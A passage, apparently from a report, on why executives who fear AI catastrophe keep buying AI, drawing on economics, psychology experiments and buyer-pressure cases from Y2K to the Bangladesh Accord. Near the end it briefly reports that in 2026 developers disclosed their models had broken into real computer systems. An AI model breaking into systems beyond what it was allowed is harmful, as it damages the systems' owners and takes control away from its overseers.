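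Companies can treat AI as the same kind of insurance. An executive who expects AI to transform the industry has good reason to buy it now, in case it does so safely. If it kills everyone, the money saved by not buying would be worthless. Expecting AI to be very powerful therefore strengthens the case for buying it more than the case against. Tan also mentions Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

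### Buying AI while backing rules against it

The example suggests that it is not hypocritical to buy from a developer while asking governments to restrain it. Suppose that a law binding every developer would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. That cut is worth $100 million to the company, about 3,400 times as much as it could achieve by quitting alone. Even if the law cost the company the whole $5 million annual benefit of AI for ten years, it would come out well ahead. The same selfish chief executive should therefore keep buying AI and also support the law.

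Fosgerau and Weibull reach a related conclusion for people who act on principle. Suppose a tax makes buyers pay for the full harm of each purchase, and the government returns the money to the public. A moral consumer who knows this has no reason left to abstain and buys whatever a selfish person would. If the tax is too low, or if people don't know where the money goes, moral consumers still hold back.

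The type of regulation also affects how much voluntary restraint can help. If a government capped the total computing power that developers could use, and they were already using all of it, a customer who left would only free some for others. Under a tax, developers could still respond to lower demand by building less. This is why Kaufmann and colleagues prefer taxes to caps in a market with socially responsible buyers, at least when the government cannot make either strict enough to solve the problem by itself.

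For now, AI customers have neither. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law. An executive who defends buying AI by pointing to a future law should therefore help to get it passed, but the free-rider problem applies here too. Most corporate leaders in Just Capital's poll said AI needs more oversight, which costs nothing to say. Lobbying costs money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that raised the law's chance of passing by one in a thousand would gain about $100,000, so it might sensibly sign a letter or send someone to testify but not pay for a campaign. The defence fails if the company's trade association is lobbying against the law.

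An impartial executive would be willing to spend far more. The company could keep using AI and spend the $5 million it gains on getting the law passed. That would save more lives in expectation than quitting if the money raised the law's chance of passing by more than 3 in 10,000.

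## What experiments show about fear, responsibility and choice

An executive who buys AI may have calculated that one company's refusal would change almost nothing, or may never have thought about catastrophe when signing the contract. The purchase looks the same in both cases, but experiments can help separate them because a researcher can change one thing, such as how much a person's choice matters, and see whether people choose differently.

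### Why an opinion about AI predicts little about a purchase

In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and found that nearly all the hotels and restaurants they visited served them courteously. When he later wrote to ask each place whether it would accept Chinese guests, almost all the replies were no. Dozens of similar comparisons followed. According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021), a 1969 review found that the correlation between what people said and what they did was rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship. Some psychologists were ready to abandon the concept of attitudes.

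Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, explained the poor results as a mismatch between the questions and the acts. An act has a target, an action, a context and a time, and an attitude predicts it well only if the two share at least the same target and action. When researchers asked pregnant women how they felt about breastfeeding rather than bottle-feeding, the answers had a correlation of 0.67 with how the women fed their babies in the six weeks after birth.

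The Yale poll's question about AI and humanity has very little in common with a purchase:

| Element | "AI could destroy humanity" | Buying an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AI in general | One seller's product |
| Action | None | Signing a contract |
| Context | The whole world | One insurer's budget and backlog of claims |
| Time | Within five or ten years | This quarter |

The Yale answer is a belief about what could happen, not an attitude in the psychologists' sense, and it leaves open whether the executive thinks buying AI is a good idea. A pollster who wanted to predict purchases would have to ask how good or bad it would be for the executive's company to buy a particular product this quarter, and a frightened executive might well answer "good".

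So psychologists would expect a weak link between fear and buying, and such a link does not show that the fear is fake. Sincere fear should still show up in other actions. In one study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, general attitudes to religion predicted single religious acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total across 100 such acts. An executive who fears AI might keep buying it but also ask sellers for safety tests, support a law or give money to safety research. One who did none of these for several years was probably not very afraid.

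LaPiere's study had another flaw that also affects comparisons of polls with company purchases. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple, just as the chief executive who answers a poll may not be the manager who picks the software.

Attitudes predict behaviour better when people have a personal stake. In one experiment, students gave their views on a proposed compulsory final exam and then had chances to campaign against it. The correlations between their views and single acts of protest ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 among the third of students the exam would affect most, compared with 0.24 to 0.42 among the third it would affect least. Attitudes also predict behaviour better when they come from direct experience. In another study, people's opinions of some puzzles matched which ones they later chose to play with much more closely if they had tried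 the puzzles than if they had only seen them described.

Executives have a large personal stake in avoiding an AI catastrophe but no direct experience of one. Many have lived through a data leak or an outage, which may be partly why they address those risks in contracts.

### From intention to action

People often don't do even what they specifically intend to do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intention of randomly chosen people to do something and compared what they did with what the other participants did.

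On average, intention rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another.) The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but acted on it more than about 64% of them.

Managers who say they "intend" to use less AI will therefore probably cut back less than they announce. The gap between intention and action may be wider in a company than in a personal decision such as exercising more, because a manager who intends to buy less AI has to persuade a boss, a budget committee and the colleagues who already use it.

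### When a refusal changes nothing

If executives keep buying AI because their own refusal would change nothing, people in experiments should behave worse when their choices matter less. The best-known research on this question involves mice.

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment with 787 participants in Bonn. Some participants watched a video of mice being gassed, then chose alone between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. About 46% took the money. The laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice, which were left over from breeding, so the experiment saved some. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did, and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice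 games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014) dispute this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*. They argue that the people who chose alone were the ones in a typical market, since shoppers usually take or leave a fixed price, as they do with fair-trade chocolate. They also counted dead mice instead of willing sellers. By that measure the two settings hardly differed, at 45.9% for people choosing alone and 47.7% for pairs, because in pairs a mouse died only if both people agreed to a deal.

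A more damaging objection is that Falk and Szech's lone choosers decided once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences with 666 people in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows the share willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less:

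| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the gap over ten rounds was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition mattered much more, partly because the method uses the lowest price each person accepted in any of the ten rounds. With each person's median price instead, the share over ten rounds was 57% in both settings, still well above 41%.

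About 60% of the people who decided alone over ten rounds changed their price at least once. At their strictest, they were as principled as people who had chosen only once, but they did not stay that strict. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good choice as permission for a worse one, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

This finding is more useful for understanding companies than the claim about markets. A firm that rejects an AI supplier will hear from that supplier again, and from its competitors, and a single yes makes it a customer. After that, its usage-based fees can rise without anyone having to decide again.

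Falk and Szech, with Thomas Neuber, then tested the effect of being pivotal more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019). They again offered people a choice between €10 and a mouse's life. Of the 252 participants, 124 decided alone and 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others in their group would choose. If even one person in a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Anyone who took the €10 kept it whatever the others did.

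If the other seven people in a group took the money at the same 46% rate as people choosing alone, the chance that all seven refused would be about 1.3% (0.54⁷). A person who gave up €10 would then save about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse when choosing alone.

Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, and every mouse in the group condition died. People were more likely to take the money if they thought their own choice was less likely to matter.

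The researchers then repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and found the same pattern. When people made the choice a second time, those who decided alone were no more selfish on average than the first time, but those in groups were. In another version, group members chose one after another, and once somebody had taken the money, almost nobody after them refused it. AI buyers are mostly in the position of those later members, since they can see that thousands of other companies have already bought.

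*Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) tested the same idea in a market. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal usually reduced the number of trades. In another, any single trader could serve the whole market, so somebody else could always make the trade instead. When each person could trade only one unit, 16% of participants tried to make trades that earned almost nothing and did comparatively great harm, compared with 83% when anyone could be replaced.

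Participants in both versions rated trading as about equally inappropriate. They acted against their own judgment of what was right, much as the business leaders in this report's title seem to be doing. Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether a few unscrupulous traders were responsible for the trading by grouping together people with middling morals, and found that trading was just as heavy.

After trading, people in the markets where anyone could trade several units were too pessimistic about how much the others cared. They took the others' trading as a sign of indifference, when many of the others were probably making the same excuse. Executives could easily make that mistake about one another. If so, they would overestimate how readily competitors would buy the AI they gave up, and underestimate how many would join them in making a demand.

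The evidence on this excuse is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people did not use it when a social norm clearly marked the selfish choice as immoral. This finding may matter little for AI, because few people regard buying office software as immoral.

Refusing was also more futile in the experiments than it is for a company. Once one member of a group of eight took the money, the others' refusals saved no mice, whereas a company that stops buying AI probably reduces a developer's sales slightly. An AI catastrophe, if it came, would be far worse than the death of eight mice.

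### Buyers who paid for ethics

Buyers sometimes pay extra to avoid harming strangers, both in laboratories and outside them. In a field experiment published in 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira labeled bulk coffee in 26 stores of a large American grocery chain, using a fair-trade label in some weeks and a meaningless label in others. Sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10% higher with the fair-trade label.

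The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. An 8% rise barely affected sales of the more expensive one, but a 9% rise on the cheaper one cut its sales by 30%, as shoppers moved to coffee without the label. So only some of the shoppers who chose ethically labelled coffee were willing to pay more for it.

The label removed most of the obstacles that Ajzen and Fishbein's principle identifies. Shoppers did not have to connect a general worry about poor farmers with their choice of coffee, because the labeled coffee was next to an unlabeled alternative. Growers also received a little more for each labeled bag sold, whatever other shoppers did, so shoppers had less excuse to think their own choice made no difference.

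A company choosing between two AI models has no label like this. Many companies already use several developers' models, so they could respond to a credible safety label without giving up AI. The coffee results suggest that some would, as long as the safer model was about as good and cost little more. But unlike a shopper, a purchasing manager spends the company's money and has to justify the extra cost to somebody else.

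### Managers deciding about AI

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran a survey experiment with more than a thousand American managers. They randomly assigned the managers to five groups. Four groups each read about one kind of regulation: a proposed general law on algorithms, the federal agency that regulates their own industry, a privacy law, or existing law that applies to AI, such as the rules on negligence and discrimination. The fifth group read about none of these. All the managers then said how important they considered various ethical issues and in how many of their company's business processes they would adopt AI in the next year.

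All four texts about regulation made managers rate safety as more important and lowered their intention to adopt AI, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* On average, managers planned to use AI in about 3.4 processes. Reading about the general law cut that number by about 16%, or roughly half a process, according to an early version of the study, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). The effect was larger at small firms, and the researchers did not find the trade-off between ethics and adoption in the car and transport industries.

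Managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget. Those who had read about regulation generally gave two or three percentage points more to planning an AI strategy, mostly by giving less to training staff and buying AI from outside suppliers. They wanted to hire more managers, too.

The text about existing law is the most interesting of the four because managers who read it became more cautious even though it announced no new duty. Some may have learned something new, but others may have started thinking about a risk they already knew of. The second explanation fits the idea that worried companies keep buying AI partly because nothing in the purchasing process reminds them of their worry at the right moment. It suggests that a question on a purchasing form might have some effect.

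A less hopeful reading of the same results is that managers who read about negligence law may rate safety as more important because accidents lead to lawsuits. The texts were about legal rules, the survey's "safety" meant safety and accidents generally, and the managers answered in 2019 or earlier, before ChatGPT. They also reported only their intentions. If Webb and Sheeran's averages are any guide, adoption would have fallen by less than the managers intended.

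In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave managers arguments about ethics instead of law. In January 2020 they recruited Americans with management experience online, about 500 for each of two studies. Participants imagined being executives at a technology company that could use an algorithm to screen job applicants, or at a bank that could use one to assess small-business loans. Each case included a reason for concern. With the hiring algorithm, for example, 71% of the people it recommended for technical jobs were men.

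In the first study, some managers read an article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, others read one arguing that a biased algorithm could still be fairer than the people it would replace, and the rest read neither. The article about unavoidable bias lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations on a sliding scale. But when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no decision, the kind a company makes when it buys AI, the article's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

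Participants who read that article also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. The argument about harm to job applicants and borrowers seems to have worked partly by making managers worry about harm to the company. An argument about catastrophe would lack that added effect, because no one could sue a company after human extinction.

Information about the alternative had a larger effect than either article. Participants who learned that the existing human process was even more unbalanced than the algorithm recommended the algorithm about 0.65 standard deviations more strongly. The equivalent for catastrophic risk would be a comparison of developers' safety records. Managers who hear that AI in general is dangerous can compare it only with doing without AI, but safety records would let them choose between developers.

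In the second study, participants read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. Half of the reports came from a physicist and repeated their points in mathematical notation. The others came from a sociologist and made the same arguments in plain words. Critical reports made managers less likely to adopt the algorithm when the reports included the mathematics, though only in the yes-or-no decision. The effect of a warning about AI on a company may therefore depend partly on who delivers it.

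*Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a 2025 survey experiment in Denmark, asked managers about policy rather than purchases. It reports that firms that saw risks in AI were more likely to support regulating it. This fits the idea that executives want rules for everyone because they can't do much alone, although the risks were AI's effects on work and society, not extinction.

### Warnings of catastrophe

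Researchers have recently begun to test how warnings of AI catastrophe affect people's beliefs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included such warnings as a side test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of how people describe AI. They gave American adults a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms, and analysed the answers of 97 who passed a reading test.

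After reading the packet in a single session, these people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence was overwhelming for the first change and strong for the second, but inconclusive on whether readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, the danger closest to catastrophe. Hou and colleagues compared each reader's answers before and after the packet but did not compare them with the answers of people who had read something neutral, so some readers may have changed their answers to match what they thought the researchers wanted.

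Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the event, half afterward put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70% or more. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

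The audience had chosen to come, so it is a poor guide to executives in general, but the difference between newcomers and experts may matter for the Yale poll. If an evening can raise a newcomer's estimate that easily, the occasion may also have caused some of the chief executives' worry, since most of them were probably new to the subject.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk, then asked them follow-up questions. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between warned and unwarned readers, but the outcome it measures is still opinion.

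None of these researchers measured whether people used less AI after the warning, though this is not hard to measure. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered questions, saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. When they had reason to care how relying on AI made them look, the share who switched fell by 6.9 percentage points, from 79%, and they gave fewer correct answers as a result. Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test to see whether fear of catastrophe reduces AI use.

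### An experiment on real purchases

No published experiment appears to test whether fear of AI catastrophe changes what companies buy. The managers in the studies above judged imaginary cases or stated their intentions, and the warnings they read were about bias or legal rules. The people who read about catastrophe were members of the public, students or researchers, and they made no purchases.

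Researchers could fill the gap by working with companies about to choose or renew an AI supplier. They would randomly give each company's decision maker one of three accurate articles, about AI prices, a data leak at an AI customer, or the risk of catastrophe. The article on the data leak would show whether these executives respond to any warning at all. For half the companies in each group, the purchasing form would also include a question about the seller's safety tests and name someone to read the answer.

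Over the next six months, the researchers would record what each company spent with each developer and whether it asked about safety. They would also offer every company a pledge to demand safety information jointly, binding only if enough others signed. The three explanations for the gap between fear and buying predict different results:

| If the main explanation is that ... | ... the article on catastrophe would |
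|---|---|
| The fear is shallow | Change poll answers but not spending, questions to sellers or pledges |
| One company cannot change anything | Leave spending alone but bring in more signatures |
| Incentives and procedure get in the way | Have little effect unless the form also had the safety question |

To measure spending, the researchers would need itemised invoices, because when a company buys AI models through a cloud provider, its payment records may show only a larger cloud bill.

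They would also need many companies. If 5% of companies would have cut back or switched developer anyway, and the article on catastrophe raised that to 10%, a study would need about 435 companies for each article, or roughly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is slightly more than the number of managers Cuéllar and colleagues surveyed, and it is much harder to get a company to share its invoices than to get a manager to answer a survey.

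## Other industries: when worried buyers changed a product and when they did not

Nobody has yet run such an experiment on AI buyers, but worried companies in other industries have tried to change what their suppliers sold them. In the 1990s they repaired the Year 2000 bug in the world's computers and got genetically modified ingredients removed from European supermarket shelves. Clothing brands had much less success improving conditions in their suppliers' factories until 2013, when a building collapse in Bangladesh pushed many of them to sign contracts that trade unions could enforce.

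### The year 2000 computer fault

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000, they might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that a customer born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. Companies feared failed payrolls, stopped production lines and scrambled accounts, and spent heavily to avoid them. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated the American cost at about $100 billion.

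Most of the harm a company feared from the Year 2000 bug would fall on the company itself, and whether it happened depended mainly on the company's own repairs. A bank that fixed its software kept its own accounts working, whatever other banks did. The danger also had a fixed date, and staff could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing what failed. In 1997 the British Standards Institution published a short definition of what a compliant product had to do, which buyers could write into contracts.

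A company whose own software was ready for the year 2000 could still have to stop work if its suppliers' computers failed. Large firms therefore sent their suppliers questionnaires about their readiness, and the suppliers had reason to question their own suppliers. From 1997, US government purchasing rules required new information technology to handle the date change.

Regulators also wanted proof of readiness. American bank supervisors set deadlines for testing critical systems, the last in mid-1999, and examined each bank's progress. In August 1998 the SEC told listed companies to describe their readiness, repair costs, risks and contingency plans. Two months later Congress limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness, which gave suppliers less reason to leave their answers to lawyers.

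There is strong evidence that fear drove the Y2K spending, because few companies would otherwise have paid programmers to search old code for dates, though some used the deadline to justify new software they already wanted. It is much less certain that the work prevented a disaster. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, even in countries such as Italy that started late and spent far less. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. Defenders of the spending answer that the late starters relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that foreign suppliers had already made.

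If Quiggin is right, the career worries that make managers follow the crowd led them, in this case, to buy too much safety.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

European supermarkets were afraid of losing their customers' trust. In 1996, soybeans that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified (GM) to survive its weedkiller began to reach Europe mixed with ordinary ones, and a large share of packaged food contained soya. In the same year the British government admitted that cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably given people a fatal brain disease, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. Shoppers who no longer believed official reassurances could easily switch supermarkets.

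GM food sold well at first. From 1996, Sainsbury's and Safeway stocked a tomato purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and many shoppers chose it because it was cheaper. In March 1998, the British frozen-food chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger rivals held out until early 1999, when newspapers took up a scientist's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats. That March, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer formed a group with Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and several other chains to find non-GM supplies. By the end of April, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé had also promised to drop GM ingredients.

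Reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged the rat study flawed. Large reviews since then have found no good evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than other foods. This mattered little to the supermarkets, because even a retailer certain the food was safe had good reason to remove it once its rivals had.

The supermarkets could act quickly because a handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries and controlled the recipes of their own-brand products. They also had an alternative source in Brazil, which exported soybeans on a huge scale and did not let farmers legally sell GM ones until 2003. Laboratories could test shipments for modified DNA, so buyers did not have to rely on exporters' claims.

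Farmers kept growing genetically modified (GM) crops that some buyers rejected if enough other buyers would take them. Monsanto sold a GM potato that resisted beetles, but a few food processors and fast-food chains bought much of North America's potato crop. Around 2000, they told farmers they did not want the GM potato. Farmers stopped planting it, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001. Soybean farmers had many more customers, including livestock farmers around the world who wanted cheap feed. GM plants covered about half of American soybean fields in 2000 and more than 90% ten years later.

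Europe's chickens and pigs kept eating GM soya. EU law does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so shoppers often could not tell which products came from those animals. Several British supermarkets required non-GM feed for their poultry, but Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-operative dropped the requirement in 2013. By then most Brazilian farmers had also switched to GM soya, and non-GM soya had become hard to find.

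The retailers probably caused much of the change on the shelves, since they acted within weeks of one another and manufacturers followed at once. But the law was changing too. The EU began to require labels on food containing GM soya or maize in 1998, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops at about the same time. The contrast between potatoes and soybeans is better evidence that concentrated buyers matter, because the same company sold both to farmers in the same country. That comparison is also imperfect, because a new insecticide killed the same beetles as the GM potato and made the potato easier to give up.

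### Codes of conduct in clothing factories

In the 1990s, famous clothing brands also had reason to fear their customers, because campaigners exposed child labour and dangerous conditions in the factories that supplied them. Many brands responded with codes of conduct that suppliers promised to follow, and auditors checked whether they did. The fair-trade coffee labels showed that some shoppers will choose ethical products, but a code gives a factory little reason to change unless the brand also changes how it buys.

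*Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke, 2018) compares retailers' orders from compliant and noncompliant factories, using records from an agent that places the orders and audits the factories for the retailers. Auditors spent a day or two in each factory and graded it from A to D, with A and B counting as compliant. Nearly 80% of the factories failed in 2012. The compliant ones received 64% more business on average, but they were also larger, more punctual and better at quality control, which could explain why retailers preferred them.

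To allow for such differences, Distelhorst and Locke compared each factory with itself over time. Among more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries between 2009 and 2012, a factory that moved from failing to passing received about 4% more orders a year, with a plausible range of 1% to 7%. A typical non-compliant factory sold about $2.5 million of goods through the agent, so a 4% increase would add $100,000 in sales. Its owner would have to pay for legal overtime and safe exits out of the profit on those sales. "Compliance does pay, but it may not pay enough," Distelhorst said in The Brown Daily Herald's *University study suggests compliance with labor standards benefits companies* (2018).

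The reward for good conditions was clear only in clothing, the industry that campaigners had targeted hardest. In furniture, toys and cookware it was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that buyers reward good conditions mainly when they fear bad publicity, although clothing factories also differ from toy factories in other ways.

One retailer appears to have given factories more orders after their working conditions worsened. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched the audit records of a North American sportswear and equipment retailer, which it calls Active, to 6,403 purchase orders from 2012 to 2015. Active had a strong reputation for looking after its suppliers' workers. Yet when a factory moved from the better half of the audit results to the worse half, its orders in the next season rose by about $243,000. The average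 factory received roughly $400,000 a season. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of $21,000 to $465,000, but none of the paper's tests suggested that Active rewarded better conditions with more orders.

At one Asian factory, auditors found 12 violations in October 2014, including illegal fines and faked records of working hours. Active's compliance staff met the managers and pressed them to improve. Over the next three months, the company's purchasing staff ordered $2.3 million of goods from the factory, about as much as in the same season a year earlier.

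Factories with more violations were no cheaper or more punctual, so Active was not chasing low prices. Its purchasing staff mostly saw working conditions as somebody else's job. Some assumed that any approved factory treated its workers well, and for several the only question about conditions was whether they could order from a factory at all. Key compliance managers did not attend the meetings where orders were divided up. Moving a product to another factory was also difficult, because most products came from a single factory and a new one needed months of samples before it could start production.

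The yes-or-no question did have some effect. Active stopped ordering from ten factories in the worse half and only three in the better half, although it recorded working conditions as the reason for only about one in five of the factories it dropped. A supplier could therefore ignore the code for years without losing any orders, then lose all of them at once.

A buyer's threat to leave works much better when factories know about it. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) compares factories that only just failed audits by the clothing retailer Gap with factories that only just passed. These factories are nearly identical except for their grades, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of failing, which makes the study the best causal evidence on codes of conduct. Until mid-2016, Gap gave failing factories advice and told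 them it was unhappy. Failing had no measurable effect on how a factory later treated its workers. From then on, Gap's purchasing department also warned failing factories that they could lose its business, and failing raised a factory's chance of passing later audits by 22 percentage points.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020), an early version of the study, covers more than 1,000 factories and confirms the improvement with inspections that Gap did not control. Factories responded most when many others could make the same product for Gap. They also responded more if they had supplied Gap for a long time, so a buyer can combine loyalty with threats.

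### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 people. Its five clothing factories had supplied Walmart, Primark, Zara's owner Inditex and many other companies. Virtually all of these companies already had standards for suppliers and said they monitored compliance, according to *WSR Success Story* (2017) by the campaign group WSR Network.

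Some retailers responded by shifting orders away from Bangladesh. *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices* (Koenig and Poncet, 2022) uses French customs records to follow the retailers that the press had linked to the building. Compared with other importers, these retailers bought less from Bangladesh afterwards and more from four countries closer to France. Total French clothing imports from Bangladesh kept rising. Shifting orders may have protected the retailers' reputations, but it did not repair any factories, and other buyers still bought the clothes.

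Other companies chose voice and backed it with a contract. Soon after the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 it had 220 corporate members. American buyers set up a separate programme, the Alliance, with weaker obligations.

Under the Accord, qualified safety engineers inspected the factories and published the results for each one. Signatories had to make sure their suppliers could pay for repairs. A factory that refused to make the repairs lost every signatory's business at once, as the union federation IndustriALL explains in *The 2018 Bangladesh Accord*. Brands also promised to maintain their relationships with suppliers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, so they could not just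 drop a supplier whose building was dangerous.

Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke these promises, and they did so twice in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that both brands settled and that the cases closed in July 2018, after each brand had met its settlement terms. According to IndustriALL, one brand, kept anonymous under the settlement, agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. That averages at most about $13,000 per factory, too little to rebuild one, but the cases showed the other signatories that the unions would enforce the contract.

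By 2017, inspectors had visited 1,800 factories and found 118,500 hazards, and factories had repaired 79% of the hazards found in the first round. The inspectors also found 32 buildings with flaws serious enough to cause another collapse like Rana Plaza. Owners closed these buildings or quickly strengthened them, which may have saved more lives than all the other repairs together.

The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has since taken over the inspections. According to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), the programme covered 1,773 factories at the end of June 2026. Inspectors had found 156,325 hazards since the start and confirmed the repair of 81%. The International Accord's web page *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* gives nearly twice as many hazards for a date three months later but the same repair rate, so the two organisations probably count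 differently.

Boilers are far behind. Factories reported that they had dealt with 73% of 23,871 boiler faults, but inspectors had confirmed only 13%, partly because they did not begin regular follow-up checks until June 2025.

These records are good evidence that factories made the repairs, but they can't show how many would have happened without the Accord, because nobody assigned factories to it at random and the government and the Alliance were also pressing for safer buildings. The best test of joint pressure is an experiment that Boudreau ran in 2017 and 2018 with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their factories, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. At a randomly chosen half of the factories, the buyers enforced a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories followed the law more closely and became slightly safer, and the share of workers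 visiting the factory clinic fell by about 15%. Wages, jobs and productivity did not measurably suffer. Badly managed factories did not improve, however, which suggests that pressure works only on suppliers that are able to respond.

Workers may have paid for some of the wider reforms through lower wages. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compares clothing workers with workers in similar industries before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first, but by 2016 they were at least 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. These changes are the combined effect of the Accord, the Alliance, a higher minimum wage and changes in what retailers ordered, so the Accord's own contribution is unknown. Factories had paid for most of the repairs, while buyers continued to press them for lower prices.

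### Conditions for effective buyer pressure

Five conditions separate the cases where buyers got what they wanted from those where they didn't:

| Condition | Year 2000 fault | GM food | Codes of conduct | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers bear the loss or the shame | Yes, the loss | Yes, lost customers | Partly, mostly in clothing | Yes, after 1,138 deaths |
| Buyers can check the standard | Yes, by changing the clock | Yes, by testing beans | Partly, since factories faked records | Yes, and the results are public |
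| A few buyers hold much of the demand | No | Yes for groceries, no for feed | Rarely | Yes, by acting together |
| Suppliers cannot easily sell elsewhere | Yes, since most buyers wanted the same | Yes for potatoes, no for soya | Rarely | Mostly |
| Promises are enforceable | Yes, by contract and regulators | Partly, by testing and labelling law | Only with a threat to leave | Yes, by arbitration |

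Buyers responded to how much a danger would hurt their business and to what they could easily demand, rather than to the size of the danger. Supermarkets removed an ingredient that scientists did not find harmful, while brands kept buying from a building that was about to collapse and kill more than a thousand people.

Four famous cases cannot prove that every condition is necessary. Companies fixed the year 2000 fault without a few dominant buyers, because each could repair or replace its own systems. The successful buyers also all knew what to ask for, and the remedies already existed. Programmers knew how to correct a date, supermarkets could buy Brazilian soya, and engineers knew how to install a fire door.

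Buyers can create some of these conditions themselves. No single brand bought enough in Bangladesh to change the whole industry, but together the Accord's members now buy from factories with 2.8 million workers, in an industry that employed about 4 million when Bossavie and colleagues studied it. A factory owner could once have replaced one unhappy customer, but now risks losing more than 200. The members also hired the engineers who made it possible to check factories against the standard, and signed the contract that made their own promises enforceable.

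They did so only when shamed into it. Before Rana Plaza, unions had proposed a similar binding agreement on factory safety that would take effect once four brands signed. Only two did, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo.

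## What customers did in 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the rogue-agent incidents

AI has had no disaster like the Rana Plaza factory collapse, but in 2026 customers twice had an obvious reason to reconsider which developers they paid. In February, the US Defense Department cut ties with Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on how the military could use Claude, and OpenAI agreed to take its place. Starting in July, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Customers who cared about either event could change their spending within days, since much of it is usage-based.

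### A customer that wanted fewer limits

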